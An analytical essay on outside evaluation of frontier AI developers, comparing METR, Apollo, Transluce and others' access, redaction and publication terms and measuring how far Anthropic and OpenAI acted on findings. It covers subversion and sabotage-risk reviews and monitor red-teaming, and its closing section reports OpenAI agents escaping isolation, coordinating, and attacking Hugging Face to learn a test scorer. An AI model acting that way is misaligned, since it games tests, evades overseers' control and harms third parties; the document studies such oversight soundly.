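Three weeks later, METR described a broader right in a note at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could accelerate other developers. The assessment may have had separate terms from the October announcement. If it did not, the categories are much broader than Anthropic suggested. Either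 way, METR could publish its main conclusions, tell readers about the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval and challenge redactions. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic's rule for new evaluators would presumably apply to Faculty at first, but in October Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

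A developer's right to approve reviews before publication makes favourable ones less informative. Suppose 30 of every 100 reviews are harsh and the developer blocks 20 of those 30. Readers see 80 reviews, of which 10 are harsh, so the harsh share falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent without any improvement in the models. A harsh review that does appear is evidence of the developer's attitude to criticism, because the developer could have blocked it. If SecureBio's review of the August risk report is critical and Anthropic publishes it intact, that will be stronger evidence of Anthropic's attitude than a critical report by METR, which Anthropic can't block.

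Anthropic justifies the lower tiers as time for new evaluators to learn how its models work. That is plausible for an organisation that has never worked with a frontier developer, since a badly run test can produce a false alarm. But Anthropic could deal with mistakes without a veto, by publishing a reply next to the report. And SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so it was not entirely new.

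Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Still, a performer would probably be reluctant to give outsiders both this much access and the right to publish. If half of genuine developers and a quarter of performers would accept METR's terms, the likelihood ratio is 2, and this evidence alone would raise the starting estimate from 30 per cent to about 46 per cent. SecureBio's terms would barely change the estimate, because nearly any developer could accept a narrow review that it can veto.

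### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 differ from one another so much that calling them a single programme is slightly misleading.

Apollo's is the largest of the four in published detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the systems that keep it, or its successors, under control. Apollo will test four claims:

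- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential.

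The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Even so, the company would find out if someone tried to report a problem discreetly.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation of this attestation rule. Suppose an approved engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions. The rule has a sensible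 purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a report shouldn't present gossip as fact. But it works badly for problems that left no written trace, where an employee's account may be the only evidence. An ordinary investigator could publish the account and state that the company disputes it.

Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing over the scope in early December. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run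 so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

Neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The wording of OpenAI's announcement made such a dispute likely, because OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage without saying who would decide what was relevant. Apollo has also said that OpenAI may withhold information it considers infeasible to share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. A single training run could support a conclusion about the incentives in that run, but it could not show that models throughout the company had never attempted subversion. Nightingale, the group Von Arx founded, expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

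METR's agreement covers two assessments. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run, which is valuable because OpenAI can't steer it towards the parts that the company has already checked. It can examine saved versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and the monitors' findings. OpenAI chose the run, but the largest one is the obvious choice and probably a harder test than a smaller one. The other assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring again, as in the summer, but the two sides had agreed to it only provisionally.

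Transluce has the shortest placement, six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses after a model's main training to measure deception and similar behaviour. It will work with a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI, and can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

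Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because developers usually use their newest models internally before anyone else can try them, and a failure there could matter more than the same failure in a released model. OpenAI has a plausible commercial reason for the rule, since a public report could reveal what an unreleased product can do. But delaying publication until that information was no longer secret would also have protected it.

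Two other terms partly make up for this. Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI approved or declined it, which would have settled much of the dispute between Meinke and Chen. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee, or go to the committee directly. The committee oversees OpenAI from inside its corporate structure. Executives can't hide a problem from it by redacting the public report, but the public would still depend on the committee to act.

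Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to find and correct faults in models during training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work but was glad of it anyway. The work may well make the models safer, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI is open to criticism, because even a developer that dislikes criticism could welcome a report that its own researchers read first and use to improve the product.

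| Evaluator | Scope and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with no announced end | Similar to internal risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and, normally, architecture | No veto. Anthropic can redact, and METR can criticise the redactions. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of one risk report | More limited than METR's | Anthropic must approve |
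| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion, six people for four months | Selected models and data, approved interviewees | Two reports. OpenAI can redact, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, then provisionally a test of monitoring | Saved models, records and monitoring data from that run | Can publish findings. OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information. |
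| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | Editorial control, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for those researchers, with some public findings |

### From "employee-like" to "not comparable"

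Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that. Transluce is one of the evaluators he was talking about and chose to work with OpenAI anyway, so its statement is better evidence that access fell short of the promise than any complaint from a rival or campaigner.

The restrictions on conversation are perhaps the clearest departure from the pledge. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who had no Slack access and could discuss company business only with approved colleagues would find it hard to do the job. The company itself promised less in its November announcement, which ITPro quotes as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

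Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims. This could be true, since an evaluator studying one training run may learn more from its complete records than from thousands of Slack messages about other projects. But an evaluator that sees only the records it requests can't easily discover that it should have requested others, and such chance discoveries are a large part of the case for having evaluators work inside a company.

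OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the company didn't need an industry standard to know what access its own employees have. METR had published proposals on 14 October and Anthropic had described its tiers the next day, so OpenAI also had examples to work from. The better defence is that OpenAI is starting small and intends to expand. Transluce says the two sides plan a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. Observers can check in the spring whether that has happened.

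Anthropic has come closer to its pledge, but only with METR, which has roughly what Amodei promised apart from the excluded information and the redactions. SecureBio clearly doesn't, because it needs permission to publish. Anthropic could fairly answer that Amodei named METR as an example and that it never promised every evaluator the top tier at once. But it would be overstating its progress if it claimed to have fulfilled the pledge with all its evaluators.

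OpenAI's terms are therefore weaker evidence of genuine reliance than Anthropic's terms with METR. They are still some evidence, because Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions and Transluce can report refused requests, and some performers would object to both. If 60 per cent of genuine developers and 45 per cent of performers would accept the four agreements, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3 and the estimate rises from 30 to 36 per cent. These percentages are guesses, as before. For a reader who thinks most performers would happily sign terms this limited, the estimate stays at 30 per cent.

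### What a given depth of access can support

Limited access can be enough to show that a problem exists, but may give little evidence that there is none. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one of a developer's 100 internal AI projects has a serious hidden problem. An evaluator examines 20 projects chosen at random, would certainly notice the problem in any of them, and finds nothing. The observer's estimate falls only to 44 per cent, because any problem would probably have been in one of the other 80. If the evaluator had examined 90 projects, the estimate would fall to 9 per cent. If the developer had picked the 20 projects, the estimate might barely change. But if the evaluator found a problem in any project, that would confirm the observer's suspicion, however limited the access.

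*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for expressing such differences. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers could use a report's level to judge how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

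Transluce's six-week pilot would probably fall near the bottom of this scale. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to continuous checking but would not reach the top, because Anthropic can withhold architecture details and METR has no obvious way to prove that the records it sees are complete. Both arrangements can still support useful conclusions, provided nobody presents a limited review as proof that the developer has its models under control.

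Even with deep access, an evaluator may have no reliable way to test what it wants to know. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do report results on tests of model behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

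An accountant can give a short opinion on a company's books because readers know roughly what checks lie behind it. AI evaluators have no common procedure, so readers need to see the evidence to judge the conclusion. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Redactions therefore do more harm than they would in a mature field, even when the developer has good reasons for them. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, METR's conclusions remained, but other researchers could no longer check its reasoning for mistakes.

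## Measuring deference: what the developer did with the findings

A developer can sign a generous contract, let the reviewer publish everything and still change nothing. Measuring deference therefore requires a list of what the reviewer asked for and what the developer did about each item. AI developers don't publish such lists in any standard form, but a few of METR's reviews give enough detail to put one together.

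### Five measures

Suppose a reviewer makes 20 recommendations and the developer adopts 12. Each of those 12 requires one unit of staff time, while each of the 8 it refuses would have required 5. The developer had already planned 7 of the 12 and none of the 8. Ten of the adopted changes take two weeks, and the other two take six months. An outsider later tests four of the changes and confirms that three work.

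| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations adopted | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The same share, weighted by cost | 12 units of 52 (12 × 1 plus 8 × 5) | 23% |
| Share adopted among those not already planned | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Share of adopted changes verified from outside | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Time to act | Median across the 12 changes | Two weeks |

The developer would presumably advertise the 60 per cent. Combining two of the measures gives the least flattering figure, which isn't in the table. The 5 adopted recommendations that the developer hadn't planned cost 5 units, and the 8 it refused would have cost 40, so the cost-weighted share of new recommendations adopted is 5 of 45, or 11 per cent.

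The weighted share also has problems. An expensive recommendation may be a bad one that the developer is right to refuse. Costs are also hard for outsiders to check. If the developer claimed that each adopted change had cost 3 units, its weighted share would double to 47 per cent.

The share of unplanned recommendations that the developer adopted comes closest to measuring deference, but outsiders can rarely calculate it. Verification is easier to arrange. An unverified change may work well, but in the example the public has only the developer's word for 9 of the 12 changes.

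Time to act should be compared with the timing of the decision that the finding should have informed. A fix that takes two weeks is too late if the model launched after one week. The median can also obscure the most important changes, which in the example may be the two that took six months.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

The best-documented count concerns gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download and retrain it and OpenAI could not take it back. Before the release, OpenAI retrained copies of the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make them in biology and cybersecurity. METR, SecureBio and another outside expert, Daniel Kang, read an early draft of the method and had an hour to question the researchers who wrote it.

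OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent but only 2 of the other 10. Eleven weeks after the release, METR (2025) published its own count of the 17 recommendations it had made, 6 of them urgent. OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted 8 as implemented and one more as partly addressed. The reviewers' lists probably overlapped, because subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's would leave the other reviewers with more urgent recommendations (six) than total recommendations (five).

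The partly addressed item was arguably the most important. METR wanted OpenAI to state what results would lead it to classify a model as having "High" capability, the danger level OpenAI was testing for. OpenAI answered that it judges test results, safeguards and other evidence as a whole. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Without the thresholds, no outsider can check the classification, so counting this as one item among 17 understates its importance.

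OpenAI gave reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

- **Let the model try each problem several times, in every test, and keep its best answer.** OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
- **Stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, to decide whether a model is High.** The reviewer thought it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought it measured something the other tests missed, and considered broader changes to the criteria out of scope for this release.
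- **Estimate how far the open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give.** OpenAI had found that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions it used for testing, so it expected to learn little.

OpenAI's refusal to drop ProtocolQA could have affected the outcome. According to METR, OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline in every biology test but ProtocolQA, which was one of four, so dropping it would have removed an obstacle to classifying a model as High. But OpenAI responded to the underlying worry by building a new test from unpublished laboratory procedures, and all its models fell short of the expert threshold on that one too. The refusal therefore looks defensible, though it was also convenient for OpenAI.

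Several of the adopted recommendations took real work. OpenAI added training data about faulty procedures, updated an outdated virology test and tried stronger ways of running the cybersecurity tests. Others mainly required OpenAI to write more clearly, for example by explaining what resources the imagined attacker had. METR could confirm most of the changes by reading OpenAI's published paper, although it did not repeat the experiments.

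OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. An earlier version of its guidelines had allowed recommendations about safeguards, but the final version did not. The most burdensome recommendations, such as postponing the release, were therefore excluded. Even if OpenAI had adopted every recommendation, that would have shown only that it deferred to METR on how to run the tests, not whether it would let a reviewer change its decision about the release.

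OpenAI also asked METR to delete a comparison between the draft and published versions of the paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR did not change its conclusions. Still, comparing a draft with the published version is the easiest way for outsiders to see what a review changed, and a developer confident that it had responded well would normally have little to lose from it. OpenAI may have applied a general rule about drafts without considering this case.

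### Anthropic's corrections after review

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. These repeated reviews show more about deference than a single review could.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It also found the public report's redactions justified, since they mostly concerned training methods that would help competitors. When METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted evidence about how the models differed, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

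The most telling change concerned the models' written reasoning, which developers read to find out whether a model intends something harmful. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of the text without giving them up. When METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

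This correction weakened Anthropic's own safety argument, and METR probably could not have found the problem unaided. The innocent explanation for the original mistake is that teams at Anthropic had not shared information with each other. A developer using auditors for show might have made the same correction for fear that an employee would contradict its first answer. METR had permission to interview staff, although it managed to interview only one before publication. If we guess that 60 per cent of genuine developers and 30 per cent of those acting for show would have investigated and admitted the mistake, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise the estimated probability that Anthropic is genuine from 30 to 46 per cent.

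METR sorts its disagreements by severity. A "significant" issue introduces real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, and a "minor" one is very unlikely to affect that conclusion. For three reviews, METR published enough information to count the issues before and after Anthropic's revisions, which gives a rough measure of how much Anthropic changed.

| Review | Before revisions | After revisions | Fall in total |
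|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | 48% |
| Sabotage risk, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 35% |
| Automated research, May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | 22% |

The percentages may have fallen because of the timing of the reviews, rather than because Anthropic became less willing to listen. In 2025, the two sides exchanged drafts for two months before Anthropic published anything, while in 2026 METR was commenting on reports that were already public. The 2025 figure also understates the changes, because some of the issues left at the end were new. The May figures include revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make, so they are accurate only if Anthropic made them.

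The March review covered a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February, METR sent comments on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised version on 3 March, less than a week later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the issues that the revisions resolved. For example, METR objected that Anthropic's main argument treated one stage of training as the likely source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages could also produce them. METR also wanted a clearer account of which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

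The remaining issues were harder to fix by rewriting. METR thought models could recognise many of Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial, which would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. It also wanted better evidence about the model's abilities than a survey of 16 employees. Its recommendations included extending automatic monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from about 10 per cent of activity to nearly all of it. Extending the monitoring would be better evidence of deference than any revision to the text, because it would cost money and might reveal embarrassing behaviour.

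METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It judged all five redactions in the report reasonable on balance, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage. METR (2026) said in its announcement that it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised one.

### A survey with a missing answer

The May review covered a different document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's other tests had become too easy for its models, so the claim rested mainly on the same survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months,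 given modest improvements to the software around it.

The survey could not support a claim of very low risk. Its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their mind, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

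METR expected Anthropic to explain the missing answer and to add the word "modest" where the report described the software improvements. Four significant issues would remain after these corrections. Besides criticising the survey, METR objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully replace researchers.

Anthropic was expected to resolve two of the nine issues. Weighted by effort, the share would be much lower, because the two corrections needed only a few words and a proper survey would take weeks. But it would be unfair to expect a new survey in a revised report about an old model, so the fairer test is whether later reports rely on better evidence.

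METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating research. But it judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish that the risk was very low. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the one that described Anthropic's original report.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review and did not redact any of it. This counts in its favour, but less than it otherwise would, because Anthropic had already allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, and a veto would have raised questions.

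### The August 2026 report and the acceleration threshold

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was noticeably less confident in that rating.

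Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed this review too. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

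METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk in all four of these reviews, so Anthropic could accept a good deal of criticism without giving up its main conclusion. The review of automated research was a harder test, because METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had reached a threshold in its own safety policy.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from, say, buying more computers. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that by the time Anthropic reaches this point, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be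 monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Admitting that it had met the threshold could therefore place a burden on Anthropic.

The events ran as follows:

- On 14 August, Anthropic's report stated that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.
- From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees.
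- In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR published its findings.
- On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, in which case the August report was wrong. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's companion study estimated that capabilities on well-specified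 tasks were now improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Anthropic denied in August that it had reached the threshold, METR disagreed on 5 November, and Anthropic changed its position five days later. At first sight, this looks like deference. Anthropic probably saw METR's findings more than five days before changing its position, because it had to read them to decide what to redact.

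There are good reasons to doubt that METR caused the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had been publishing its own rising estimates. The document released with Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for its Haiku model gave about 1.7. The first S-1 statement also came out before METR's report or at about the same time. Anthropic's own estimates could have passed a threshold of 2 within a few months, whether or not anyone reviewed them.

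Anthropic also gave different grounds from METR's. The amended filing based the decision on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. Since the threshold covers both observation and expectation, Anthropic could accept that the threshold had been met without conceding that the July models had already crossed it. This avoids the awkward question of whether the safeguards attached to the threshold should have been ready in the summer. But the distinction may also be sincere, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, which falls partly below the threshold, and covered well-specified tasks, whereas the policy concerns overall capabilities.

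ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report on Anthropic's compliance with its policy and new safety and security measures.

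McCandlish's agreement makes the sequence weaker evidence of deference. If senior staff privately agreed with METR all along, METR may have changed only what Anthropic was willing to say in public, which is still a useful effect of outside review. Anthropic may also have had a legal motive. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving important facts out of its filings, and METR's report had just made this fact much harder to leave out.

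Anthropic's decision to invite METR is stronger evidence in its favour than the resulting change of position. According to McCandlish, the process began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. Shortly before a share sale, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, on a question where an unwelcome answer was fairly likely. If 50 per cent of genuine developers and 40 per cent of performers would have changed their position as Anthropic did, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and the change raises the estimated probability that Anthropic is genuine only from 30 to 35 per cent.

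An observer could learn more from what Anthropic does afterward. If it corrected the August report and cited METR's evidence as the reason, that would be hard to explain without deference. Costly new safeguards would also be evidence of deference, but only to the extent that they exceeded what the policy already required at the threshold.

### OpenAI's monitoring pilot

It should be easier to find out whether a developer has fixed a technical weakness than why it changed its mind, because someone can test the fix. But the terms of a review can still prevent this check, as the summer exercise at OpenAI shows. In that exercise, METR and Redwood Research examined the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

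The exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The public has seen only a broad summary of the 61-page report. According to CNA, OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI says it adopted everything in that category, but no outsider has verified any of it. The public also doesn't know how many findings fell outside the category, or what OpenAI did about them. Outsiders can't tell exactly how long OpenAI took to act, either. It reported the patches by 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended, but may have made them in August.

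It is also unclear how much of the improvement was a response to the review. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so some of the patches may have been part of that expansion. OpenAI said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards. This is plausible, because the system protects the company from its own agents, but a developer that cared little for outside oversight would probably have fixed the holes for the same reason.

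None of this suggests that OpenAI misreported the fixes. Repeating the tests would take staff time on both sides, and three weeks was short even for the original work. METR's provisional agreement to test the monitoring again gives OpenAI a simple way to settle whether the fixes work. If the evaluators return, repeat the old tests and publish the number of fixes that hold, that number can replace the zero. If OpenAI let the agreement lapse without explanation, its claim to have patched everything would deserve less weight.

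### Working out who caused a change

Even a complete list of changes does not show why the developer made them. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic have people attack its monitoring systems to look for flaws. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which it had done this at Anthropic. The exercise must have begun before METR published the recommendation, so it was not a quick response to the published review. Anthropic had seen a draft of the review in February, which might have prompted the exercise, but it is more likely that the two sides had already agreed on it.

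A developer could largely solve this problem by giving the reviewer a dated list of planned changes before seeing any findings. The list could stay confidential, with the reviewer publishing only how many recommendations were already on it. A developer using the review for show could pad the list to look well prepared, but each added item would reduce the number of changes it could credit to the review. It could also leave planned changes off the list to appear more deferential, so the reviewer would need to check the list against internal records or ask the engineers responsible.

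Others may have suggested the same change. An internal team at Anthropic wrote its own reviews of the sabotage reports while METR was reviewing them. If both objected to the same paragraph, nobody outside the company can tell which objection led Anthropic to rewrite it. Which one it was may not matter much for safety, but a developer that acts only when its own staff agree with the outside reviewer defers less than its revisions suggest.

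The number of disagreements can also fall because the developer persuades the reviewer. During the March review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR dropped or downgraded some objections because the answers satisfied it. METR handles this well by marking issues resolved through private correspondence separately from those resolved by revisions to the report.

Easy recommendations inflate the adoption rate even when everyone is honest. Reviewers notice unclear sentences and missing definitions, and developers fix them quickly. Both of the expected corrections in the May review were of this kind. Reporting the rate separately for important recommendations helps, as METR did in the gpt-oss review by marking some as urgent. But urgent recommendations can also be easy to carry out, and the 14-day limit in that review had excluded any that required a lot of work.

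The hardest problem to detect is a reviewer that asks only for what it expects to get. Suppose the reviewer in the opening example wanted all 20 changes but guessed that the developer would refuse 8 of them, and left 6 of those off its list to avoid a pointless argument. The developer would then adopt 12 of 14 recommendations, or 86 per cent, though it would have made the same 12 changes if given the full list. Over several years, a rising adoption rate might show only that the reviewer had learned what not to ask for. A reviewer could also lower the rate by adding demands it expects to trade away.

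Reviewers have reasons to hold back recommendations. They want the developer to read the report, which is less likely if it contains a long list of impossible demands, and some may hope to be invited again. A reviewer could counter this by writing down everything it would recommend before discussing scope or feasibility with the developer, then publishing how many of those items it later dropped. METR already does something similar for the developer's side by publishing its reviews of the original and revised reports together. Readers can see which objections disappeared and judge whether the change that removed each one was a real improvement. This requires the developer to let the reviewer describe earlier drafts, which OpenAI did not allow in the gpt-oss case.

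## Watching what happens when findings are unwelcome

Most of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports did not overturn the company's main conclusion, so they were easy to accept. An observer learns more when a reviewer wants something the developer would much rather avoid.

Suppose one developer takes outside review seriously and another, the performer, uses it for show. A reviewer asks each to rewrite a paragraph at a cost of 1, and both do it. The reviewer then finds a fault that would take a month to fix, and the delay would cost either developer 30 in lost sales. The genuine developer values avoiding the harm at 40, so it waits. The performer values avoiding the harm at 5 and expects to lose another 10 in reputation if people learn that it ignored a warning. The total of 15 is less than 30, so it launches on time. An embarrassing report can also distinguish the two, since the performer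 has usually neglected more.

Publicity weakens the test. If the fault is already widely reported, the performer might lose 30 in reputation by ignoring it, and then it would wait too. A developer that gives way under heavy public pressure has therefore revealed less than one that gives way when it could have refused quietly. Outsiders seldom hear about the quiet cases, and mostly learn of conflicts that were too public to hide or that ended with somebody complaining.

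### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which many tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe the incident and their dealings with OpenAI in unusual detail.

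OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July. The same day, it announced that they would publish the terms and scope of their engagement and their findings (OpenAI, 2026). This limited OpenAI's options a little before anybody knew what the evaluators would find, although the company kept the right to redact any non-public information except the terms and general scope.

The planned two days grew into three visits:

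| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | State of the evaluators' knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | They could draw no confident conclusions, partly because they were unsure how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but most of the relevant activity was missing. |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They had a nearly complete record and could work out who did what, and when. |

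After the first visit, the evaluators asked OpenAI for broader data but said they could also continue with what they had, as long as they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time. On the second visit, the evaluators took 15 messages about the attack and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They succeeded for only three messages. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It invited the evaluators back and gave them a much fuller set.

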